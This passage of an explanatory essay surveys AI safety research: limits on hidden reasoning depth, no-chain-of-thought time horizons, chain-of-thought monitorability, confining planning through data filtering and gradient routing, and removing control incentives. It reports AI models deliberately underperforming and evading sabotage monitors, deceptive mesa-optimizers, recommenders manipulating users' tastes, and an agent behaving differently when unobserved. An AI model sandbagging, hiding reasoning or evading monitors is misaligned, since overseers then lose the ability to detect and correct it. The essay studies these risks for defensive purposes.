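For example, a model with 60 layers and 8,192 values per token, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of values per token raises the depth to 5,400, while doubling the layers instead raises it to 10,320. Sheffield and colleagues, who did this work at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. None of the open models that reason in text exceeds 17,000.

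Their measure treats a token as readable if the model first learned it from material that people can understand and nobody has since added new kinds of output or repurposed the old ones. Developers can therefore calculate the depth before training. But the depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, so it stays the same if a model uses less than that, or if its writing becomes unclear or even turns into gibberish.

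### How much models can do without writing

Another approach is to forbid written reasoning and measure how hard a task the model can still do. Researchers often report the result as a 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Redwood Research estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes for mathematics without written reasoning, and found that the horizon of Anthropic's leading models had been doubling every nine months.

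The horizon of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is probably much longer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests on 37 sets of problems, with instructions to answer immediately. Several of the results, next to those of the earlier GPT-5.5, were:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
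| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% |

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which made its limit hard to locate. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of much longer problems and assumed that Astra would fail them all, the estimate fell to 19 minutes. Overall, they judged the horizon to be between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. They had expected, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

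The estimate depends heavily on which tasks are included. The median horizon was only 2 or 3 minutes among the 16 sets that could individually give a usable one, similar to GPT-5.5's overall figure of 3 minutes. That median leaves out the sets Astra had mastered, so it probably understates the change. The horizon is also much shorter at an 80% success rate, about a minute and a half with the imaginary sets included.

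In the discussion of these results, one commenter argued that 4 minutes is enough for a person to think about wanting to escape and about which first steps would look harmless. A model could repeat such thoughts throughout a long task. Another commenter replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan an escape or evade good monitors if the company running the model is competent, but found the trend extremely concerning.

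The horizon measures how long a task would take a human, but both comments treat it as the model's thinking time. A model may match 15 minutes of human work by recalling facts or doing many calculations in parallel, without making a 15-minute plan. Repetition also helps less than it seems to, because a standard transformer can form the same short plan at every token but has to put something into the text to extend that plan past its last layer.

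### Ways around the limit

Models can get more hidden computation from filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. Counting from 1 to 500 after a question gives a transformer 500 more positions at which to calculate. In the tests of Astra, this raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from padding multiplication problems with zeros. But filler made no difference to Astra's performance on some tasks, and shorter runs of it made Astra worse at a numerical task about scheming.

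Filler leaves the order of the layers unchanged, so it adds almost no serial depth. In chess terms, it could let a network compare more moves but not look further ahead. Comparing more moves may still help the network find a good plan within the same number of steps.

Latent reasoning does add depth. In COCONUT, a design from Hao and colleagues at Meta, the model feeds the internal values from its top layer straight back to the bottom without turning them into a word. With 100 such steps, the opaque depth of the 60-layer model above would rise from 5,160 to 516,000. A memory that stores internal values between conversations could raise it with no fixed limit, because the model could keep reading old results, working on them and storing new ones.

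Looped transformers are a milder change. They run the same layers several times before producing a token, so looping the 60-layer model four times would give a depth of about 20,640. Looping doesn't have to increase depth, since a 60-layer model looped twice is about as deep as a 120-layer model run once. But looping brings back the property that worried Maxwell about recurrent networks, since adding passes after training might lengthen the network's plans.

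It isn't always obvious whether a design has hidden steps. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between rounds, but only 1.1 times if they can.

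Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

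### Penalties on running time

Developers could penalize computation during training instead of imposing a fixed cap. Hubinger and colleagues expected this to discourage mesa-optimization, because the penalty would favor heuristics that the base optimizer works out in advance over a search run later.

Their toy model shows the effect if we add a penalty. In the earlier example, a network facing *N* kinds of situation did best with *N*/2 bits of internal optimization. If each bit that the network applies at run time now costs *t*, the quantity to maximize becomes:

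*(P − f(x))/N + (1 − t)x*

With f(x) = x², the best *x* falls to (1 − t)N/2, so a penalty of t = 0.5 halves the amount of internal optimization. If search also needs 400 bits of machinery before it does anything useful, it is worthwhile only when *N* is greater than 80, up from 40 without the penalty. The penalty would prevent search altogether in an environment with 60 kinds of situation, but would only halve it in one with 100.

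A penalty on running time can only affect a model if training can change that time. A standard transformer takes the same time for every forward pass whether it searches or not, so the penalty wouldn't discourage search. It could work on a model that can vary how many loops it runs. Applying it to a chain of thought would discourage reasoning that people can read without limiting hidden reasoning.

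Hubinger and colleagues also warn that time penalties have a drawback. If an optimizer arises anyway, the penalty favours one whose mesa-objective takes little computation to evaluate. Suppose a chess network has 1,000 units of computation per move. Counting the material in a position takes 1 unit and estimating the chance of winning from it takes 50, so the network can evaluate 1,000 positions by material but only 20 by chance of winning. If the side with more material usually wins in training, a network that seeks material may score better than one that seeks to win, and lowering the computation limit increases its advantage.

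### Is the fastest solution safe?

Some researchers also hoped that time penalties would prevent deception in particular. A deceptively aligned network has to keep checking whether training is over, which an honest network can skip. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano therefore asked whether the fastest way to solve a problem could ever involve deception. Researchers often study this question with minimal circuits, which solve a task using as few basic operations as possible.

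Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that they could be. He considered tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". A circuit could store the answers to a few such tasks, but with enough of them, it takes less computation to include a learning procedure that finds a suitable model for each set of examples and runs it. The pressure for speed applies to the whole circuit, so it favours a fast learning procedure, but that procedure need not choose the fastest models. If it chooses simple ones instead, some may be deceptive optimizers.

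The last step combines all these tasks into a single task that begins by picking one of them at random. The minimal circuit for the combined task contains the same learning procedure, and on at least one input it runs a deceptive model. If this argument is right, it also undermines the 2019 conjecture that a minimal circuit is never a mesa-optimizer.

The argument assumes that the fastest solution to some natural set of tasks is to learn, and that this learning goes wrong on at least one of them. One commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution directly, but the fastest circuit could contain good heuristics for each task and skip the learning. Hubinger replied that some sets of tasks are too large for that. For example, if the tasks are to find the lowest point of every possible bowl-shaped curve, it is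 hard to do much better than a general method such as gradient descent.

Another commenter pointed out that the proof doesn't use any property of deception or the fact that the circuit searches. It shows only that if a minimal circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is also a single task with a deceptive minimal circuit. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but said that the story about learning made its assumptions plausible. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that speed guarantees safety, but doesn't show how often fast solutions are deceptive. Hubinger concluded that time penalties can't be the whole solution to inner alignment but might be part of one.

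### Trading hidden planning for readable text

A cap on hidden computation is most useful if it forces long plans into text that people or other models can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests that support this. When a model needed a chain of thought to do a task, it struggled to do the task well while evading a monitor that read the chain. But a cap doesn't guarantee that the text will be informative. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that a transformer can in principle hide a computation inside ordinary-looking text, and they expect that enough training would teach it to do so.

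Recent evidence is discouraging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning its chain of thought is less useful for detecting what it is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack quotes the system card, OpenAI's longer technical report, as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability across most output lengths.

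OpenAI obtained these results largely by instructing the model to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and suggested that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. A depth limit should produce this pattern, since a model can do a short task without writing anything useful about it. Sheffield and colleagues think a deeper architecture may have contributed to the decrease, but the public evidence doesn't establish the cause.

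Short tasks can still be dangerous. Deciding to give a wrong answer on a test takes much less reasoning than planning an escape, so a cap that forces a model to write out an escape plan might still let it hide a decision to cheat. Lowering the cap would expose more such decisions, but the model would also lose hidden reasoning that makes it quick and accurate at ordinary work. Competing developers have a reason to allow more hidden reasoning instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further than OpenAI, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

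## Can internal planning be confined to harmless domains?

A chess network that can plan only about chess isn't much of a threat, however many moves ahead it plans. In 2020, Krueger drew this kind of boundary between planning inside the intended software environment and planning about hardware or people. The boundary restricts what a network plans about without limiting how well it plans.

Maxwell had asked for an easy way to detect a crossing, and Krueger did not offer one. What the network is reasoning about isn't a reliable sign. A language model that predicts the next page of a novel may have to work out how a prisoner will talk a guard into opening a door. It is reasoning about people without trying to affect them, but a model could use the same reasoning to persuade its own operator to do something. A probe that detected the concept of a guard or an operator could not distinguish these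 cases.

A better test would borrow from the experiments on Leela. Researchers would alter the model's internal prediction of how the operator will respond and check whether its output changes. If the output changes, the model is choosing its words partly for their effect on the operator. But a good assistant also chooses its words by predicting whether the user will understand them, so this test would flag ordinary helpfulness too.

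### One planner or many?

Confinement is harder if planning learned in one domain carries over to others. Maxwell feared it would, because one general mechanism takes fewer parameters than a separate mechanism for each kind of writing.

The commenter who brought up "a" and "an" doubted that GPT builds planning machinery and then applies it to new subjects. On this view, a transformer readily considers several possibilities in parallel and picks the one that looks best, in whatever domain it learns about. Knowledge of almost any domain helps with predicting text, so a text predictor would learn to do this for fixing an oil leak as well as for ending a story.

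Both accounts predict planning in domains that nobody chose to train, but they differ in what a developer could do about it. If one planner serves every domain, leaving chess out of the training data hardly helps, because other text will train the same planner, but disabling that planner would disable planning everywhere. If each domain has its own planner, a developer could remove the dangerous planners and keep the rest, but would have to find every dangerous one.

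An experiment could test whether a language model uses the same machinery to plan in chess as in other domains. Researchers would find and switch off the components that the model relies on for chess lookahead, then test it on unrelated planning, such as scheduling deliveries, and on something that needs no planning, such as defining words. Suppose that its accuracy at chess falls from 80% to 30%. If its accuracy at scheduling also falls, from 70% to 25%, while its definitions stay as good as before, the two kinds of planning share machinery. If scheduling stays at 70%, they probably don't. Defining words is a control, because switching off a component that simply processes the prompt would hurt performance on all three tasks.

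The existing evidence is less direct. Leela and the Sokoban agents each play only one game, so they can't show whether planning is shared between domains. Their internal mechanisms are closely tied to their games, but training on one task doesn't reward anything more general. The Qwen-3 experiments are a little more informative. The largest model planned reliably enough to choose "an" when the upcoming noun required it, yet it did little backward planning for rhymes. A fully general planner should have helped with both.

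Some evidence on how networks organize concepts suggests that planning may be hard to confine. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) forced a language model to learn to predict the word "California" through a single internal value. That value also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although nothing in the training had directed those words to it. Networks seem to reuse internal features for related purposes, but chess and deception may have much less in common than these words do.

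### Narrow tasks and fixed data

The most reliable way to confine planning is to train on a narrow task. A Sokoban agent receives information about walls, boxes and targets but none about its computer or the people running it, so it can't include them in a plan no matter how well it searches. Training on a narrow task is also less likely to produce a search in the first place. But ordinary text prediction is a very broad task. Researchers do train small language models only on simple children's stories, but such models aren't much use for anything else.

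Krueger suggested using a fixed dataset, rather than data collected while the system runs, for systems that don't yet understand their physical environment and have no incentive to learn to control it. The model then can't learn by trying something and watching how its operators react, but it can still read about them. Maxwell thought an internal planner might look for side-channel attacks, which exploit the machinery around a program, and that this would be especially risky if the model had read about such attacks. A fixed dataset also rules out most reinforcement learning, because the agent's actions generate new data.

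### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove text about a chosen subject before training. The most thorough tests of this method have targeted text about dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

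The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. By comparison, a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

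Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model did. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Token filtering might suit Krueger's boundary, since a fact about how companies monitor their models could easily appear as one sentence in an article about something else.

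Filtering the training data probably wouldn't remove the ability to plan, however. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Planning ability is probably like these tendencies in this respect, because novels, recipes, legal arguments and chess records all contain plans, which leaves no small set of documents to remove. A filter could at most keep a planner from learning the facts it would need to plan about hardware, security systems or its own operators.

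*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment close to this, in which a keyword filter removed discussion of AI from the training data. The filtered model gave misaligned answers less often than an unfiltered one. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well had a much larger effect. These documents made up only about 1% of the training tokens but cut misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 9%. A developer who removed everything about AI would lose these examples too. The experiment measured the models' answers, not what they knew about their own situation or whether they planned.

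A developer might also give the model false information about its situation. O'Brien and colleagues tried the equivalent in biology by adding documents with deliberate errors. They found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering alone, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on biology tests. They guess that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

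### Localizing an ability and removing it

Cloud and colleagues take a different approach, called gradient routing. The network learns from all of the data, but training directs what it learns from certain examples into a designated part of the network, which the developers later delete.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, use a version that is easy to write down. In its simplest form, it multiplies each gradient descent step, of size η, by a mask *m*:

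*change in weight = −η × m × gradient*

When the network trains on a text about the subject to be removed, *m* is 1 for weights in the designated part and 0 for all others, so only the designated part learns from it. The developers switch off the designated part for some of the texts on other subjects, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. At the end, they set the designated weights to zero.

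Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they designated one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units for biology. To test how thoroughly the knowledge had been removed, they retrained the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that knowledge. They ran the same test on models trained on filtered data and on models treated with RMU, a method for suppressing knowledge after training.

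| Method of removal | Steps to recover | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related sciences | 350 | 92 million |
| Localizing biology and deleting it | 350 | 92 million |

Localization was as durable as strict filtering and preserved more knowledge of the related sciences. It made training on general knowledge about 5% or 6% less efficient.

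Its main advantage is tolerating incomplete labels. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. Although the unlabelled text came to 144 million tokens, after the deletion the model predicted Spanish only as well as if it had read about 1 million. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the designated part has learned to handle a subject, it also helps with unlabelled examples of that subject, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct.

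Absorption would be essential for removing planning, because nobody can label every text that planning helps predict. A developer might label chess games and logic puzzles, direct what the network learns from them into a designated part, and hope that planning learned from unlabeled text collects there too. If the network uses one planner across domains, the designated part might absorb all of it, and deleting that part would also remove the planning that makes the model useful. If the network uses separate planners, the deletion might remove only the ability to play games.

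Cloud and colleagues also used routing on an agent's behaviour, which is closer to the problem of a wrong mesa-objective. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. They wanted it to go to the diamond, but only some episodes had a training signal that showed which one it had reached. The agent could see which squares were under oversight. With ordinary rewards and penalties, it learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.

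In the routed version, the agent had two modules. When it reached a square under oversight, training updated only the diamond module or only the ghost module, depending on what was there. After training, the researchers deleted the ghost module and ran the agent on the diamond module alone. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30%. It headed for diamonds even without oversight, because deleting the ghost module removed the ghost-seeking behaviour instead of teaching the agent when to hide it.

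The researchers knew both destinations in advance and could recognize each one. Developers would have no such label for an unwanted mesa-objective, and if they could identify it reliably, they would already have solved much of the problem. Cloud and colleagues also point out that their method requires the remaining module to act sensibly by itself, which isn't true in general.

None of these filtering and localization experiments tested mesa-optimization. They removed knowledge of biology, medicine or a language, or the habit of going to one kind of square, and the researchers did not check whether any of the networks searched internally. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest trained with gradient routing had 0.7 billion.

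### Recovering what the data left out

A model may be able to infer a fact that never appears explicitly in its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on examples that only implied a fact. The models could then state it directly and use it in new kinds of tasks, without writing out any reasoning. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 was better at this than GPT-3.5, so filtering training data may become less effective at hiding facts as models improve.

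Suppose a developer removes from the data every statement that staff review the model's work overnight, but leaves in thousands of logs in which errors made in the afternoon are gone by morning. A model might infer from these logs that the review happens. To prevent this, the developer would have to recognize every combination of individually harmless documents that reveals the review.

A model can also learn facts about itself from training. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that language models can infer what behaviour they are being trained to display. Filtering documents cannot remove this source of information, because it comes from the training itself.

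Someone can give a filtered model the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. A method called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. But none of their defences held when they combined further training with passages in the prompt.

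These were attacks, but ordinary use would also give an agent many of the facts that Krueger's boundary excludes. An agent that maintains a company's servers has to know which machines it can reach, what permissions it has and whom to ask for approval. Even if a developer left all of this out of training, the agent would learn it from its first instructions.

### What a general assistant needs to know

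In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their documents to filter out biology related to weapons, even though it is a small subject. Some were removed only because the filter was imprecise. According to Shilov and colleagues, when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Better classifiers would help with biology, but filtering out people, computers and organizations would still remove a lot of data because these are large subjects. A model that knew nothing about them could not write a tactful email or find out why a website is down.

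Harmless and harmful planning share abilities as well as facts. Predicting how a colleague will react to bad news helps an assistant word a message kindly, and the same ability would help a deceptive model avoid suspicion. Cloud and colleagues call such abilities entangled and accept that removing one may necessarily harm another, though they think localization could reduce the damage.

Confinement is therefore practical for a chess engine and probably for many other specialized systems, but much less practical for a general assistant. Krueger did not think knowledge of the physical world was necessarily dangerous in a system with no incentive to control it, but he worried that a good model of the world would make an AI much more likely to infer that it should control the world and not just predict it.

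## Can the incentive to control the environment be removed?

Krueger's main proposal in 2020 was to remove a model's reasons for instrumental goal-seeking, which means pursuing something, such as influence over people, because it helps to achieve something else. The proposal doesn't limit the model's knowledge or lookahead, so a general assistant could still learn about people and computers and plan as far ahead as its work required. Krueger wanted AI systems to be like a football pundit with no bet on a match, who can predict it in detail without wanting to affect it. A pundit who has money on the result and can reach the referee has a reason to interfere.

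### Control incentives as paths

A system has a control incentive when its training objective gives it a reason to control part of its environment. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely using causal influence diagrams. Each diagram shows the agent's decision, its score (called utility) and the other relevant variables, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision to that variable and on to the utility.

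The main example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly and also change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. Suppose the recommender shows a user 100 posts a week for two weeks. At first, she clicks on 40% of gardening posts and 30% of posts meant to provoke outrage. After a week of outrage posts, her click rate on them rises to 70%, while a week of gardening posts leaves her tastes unchanged.

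| Posts in weeks 1 and 2 | Actual clicks | Clicks if her tastes stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 80 | 80 |
| Gardening, outrage | 70 | 70 |
| Outrage, gardening | 70 | 70 |
| Outrage, outrage | 100 | 60 |

A recommender that maximizes actual clicks will show outrage in both weeks. This loses ten clicks in the first week but gains more than that in the second, because it changes the user's tastes.

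Everitt and colleagues define the incentive by comparing an optimal policy's score with the score the same policy would get if a single variable took the value that a different decision would have given it. If the two scores differ for every optimal policy, there is a control incentive on that variable. In the example, two weeks of outrage posts earn 100 clicks, but would earn only 60 if the user had the tastes that gardening posts would have given her, so the recommender has an incentive to control her tastes.

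A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. If a week of outrage posts raised her interest only to 40%, two weeks of them would earn 70 clicks. Gardening would still be the best choice, and the recommender would gain nothing by changing her tastes. The diagram is therefore most useful when there is no path, because then no choice of numbers can create the incentive.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects this incentive to intention. Under the paper's definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

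The diagrams cannot show how strong an incentive is, and engineers can draw them only if they know what affects what. The diagrams also describe optimal policies, which trained networks may not follow.

### Cutting the path

Everitt and colleagues suggest changing the recommender's score so that it earns points for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original tastes. The recommender would still have a reason to choose posts the user likes, but no reason to change her tastes. For this to work, the predictions must leave out the effects of earlier posts. For example, the developers could train the model to predict clicks on each post when the user sees it by itself.

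Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this approach. Farquhar is also the first author of the paper on MONA, the one-step training method. Developers first identify any "delicate" state, meaning parts of the environment for which it is hard to write a good reward and which deliberate action could easily damage. A user's political beliefs are one example. Training then scores each action by:

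*the reward from the action, if the delicate state developed as it would have under a default action*

Developers can estimate that development by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, assuming a rule for how the state normally changes, or freezing the state at its current value. The last column of the table freezes the user's tastes, which makes two weeks of gardening posts the best choice.

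In another of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It is therefore indifferent to where the person is and has no incentive to keep them there. Krueger preferred this kind of indifference for human opinions, since an AI system with an incentive to preserve them might try to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

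Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are also harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to damage it, and they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. Beyond one step ahead, experiments alone can't isolate the part of an action's effect that passes through the delicate state, so developers also need a simulator or additional assumptions. These requirements are manageable for a toy recommender, but a general assistant's delicate state would include its operators' beliefs, its monitoring software and much else, and nobody has a reliable causal diagram of all this.

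### When the learning algorithm reveals an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that short-sighted training can fail to remove this incentive even when the reward stays the same. Such training seems to offer a simpler solution because an agent that learns only from its immediate reward should have no reason to invest in changing its environment.

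"Auto-induced distributional shift" occurs when a system's outputs change the data it later receives. For example, a recommender may change its users' tastes. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive weren't there. In their terms, short-sighted training usually hides the incentive to cause such shifts without removing it, and changing the learning algorithm can reveal it.

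They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. It earns the following rewards:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more immediately but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to ignore all future rewards, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has found the long-term incentive it was meant to ignore. Ordinary learning algorithms passed this test almost every time.

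The next experiment added population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. Each agent still learned only from immediate rewards, but by the time the agents were compared, their past actions had already affected their present rewards. A habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −0.5, so selection copies the cooperator.

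The same thing happened in a prediction task with no rewards. The system had to predict two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying at the next step. Suppose each number has a variance of 1. Guessing zero for both gives a total squared error of 2 on average. Guessing just above 0.5 for one raises its error to about 1.25 but eventually cuts the other's to 0. Ordinary training kept guessing near zero, while population-based training often learned to guess above 0.5 for one number, which made the other easier to predict.

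An outer selection process isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, with no population and no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute this to a misleading correlation. If an agent alternates between equally long phases, cooperating 95% of the time in one and defecting 95% of the time in the other, most of its cooperation follows cooperation and most of its defection follows defection. Averaged over both phases, cooperating earns about −0.1 and defecting about −0.4, although defecting would have earned half a point more at every step.

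These results matter for real systems because developers often run an outer selection process without thinking of it as training. A company might train each version of a recommender on immediate clicks, then keep whichever version gets the most clicks over a month. Selecting this way can favour versions that change users' tastes, even though no version learned from long-term results.

### Context swapping

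Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to remove the revealed incentive. They run several copies of the environment and move each agent to a different copy at every step. The next agent to arrive then gets the benefit of an agent's cooperation, so selection no longer favours cooperating.

In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was in small populations with very frequent selection, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

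Context swapping worked less well in a simulated news recommender, where it did not solve the problem of the recommender changing users' interests. In this simulation, showing people a topic increases their interest in it, and people who like what they see use the service more. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. At a given level of accuracy, the extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on a weak version might have missed it.

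Farquhar and colleagues later repeated the recommender experiment 100 times. Context swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in users' tastes, but eventually it made the recommender more accurate and the drift larger. They explain that swapping only weakens the incentive, since agents return to the same environments, and that the copies also become less alike over time. Path-specific objectives reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused a little, because simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see.

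This is encouraging for Krueger's approach in small systems whose designers know the causal structure. But it doesn't support his guess that managing incentives would work for systems with up to a million times human intelligence, since none of these systems came anywhere near human ability.

### Prediction without control

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through its answers. If investors trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts would have an incentive to make predictions that come true because people believe them.

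The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. Some of the oracle's answers, chosen at random, are hidden from everyone until the outcome is known, and only those answers earn a score. Suppose the operators hide one forecast in a hundred. The oracle's expected score is:

*1/100 × expected accuracy when nobody reads the forecast*

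The oracle's score depends on what happens only when nobody has read the forecast, so the forecast can't affect the score through people's reactions.

In return, the oracle answers a narrower question. It predicts whether the bank will fail if nobody sees the forecast, which may differ from what happens once people see it. The operators also have to be able to check the answers, and they learn from only one in a hundred. If the oracle also values its scores on future questions, the incentive to control its environment returns, because it could use its forecasts to persuade readers to ask easier questions later.

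### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose a more ambitious plan for prediction without control, called Scientist AI. The system would use a model of the world to estimate the probability that a statement is true, and would have no persistent goals of its own. The researchers treat agency as a matter of degree and acknowledge that such a system might acquire some despite its design.

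*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a semi-formal safety argument for the Predictor, the system's central component. Many of its authors work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea.

Scientist AI changes both the data and the training rules. A language model trained on "the Earth is flat" learns to continue text of that kind. Scientist AI would instead receive the statement that a particular source claimed the Earth was flat, and would separately estimate the probability that the claim is true. This is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating its sources. If a person writes that she wants power, the Predictor should learn that she wrote it and evaluate possible reasons why, without adopting that goal.

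Under the training rule, called consequence invariance, the effects of deploying a prediction must never influence training. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of statements, so it can lose points for bad forecasts but can't gain any by changing the future. Developers may not even choose between versions by their accuracy after deployment, because that would be the kind of outer selection process that made short-sighted training fail in Krueger's tests. They may, however, record what happened and include it in the training data for a later Predictor.

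Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical test. Suppose that a future coin toss is equally likely to land heads or tails, and nothing in the past distinguishes the two. Swapping "heads" and "tails" in every question should then leave the Predictor's answers unchanged. If the answers change, they might be favouring one outcome. Bengio and colleagues prove that ideal predictions, based only on the prior assumptions and the data, pass every test of this kind. A real Predictor might not, because it makes errors. They also concede that checking whether training follows the rule would be difficult from behaviour alone.

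Another part of the system, called scaffolding, could still take actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffolding proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how much the patch would raise the chance of specific harms, and a guardrail would block the patch if the increase was too large. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics could also be used to train an agent. That would make the approach more useful, but the current safety argument covers only the Predictor.

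The proposal remains far from a working system. Bengio and colleagues list what the data conversion must achieve but do not provide an algorithm for it. Their argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or interactions between several Predictors. Critics also argue that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading AI models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match.

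### Goals that training did not choose

The Predictor, the path-specific recommender and the counterfactual oracle all depend on training objectives that don't reward controlling the environment, but a training objective does not determine the mesa-objective.

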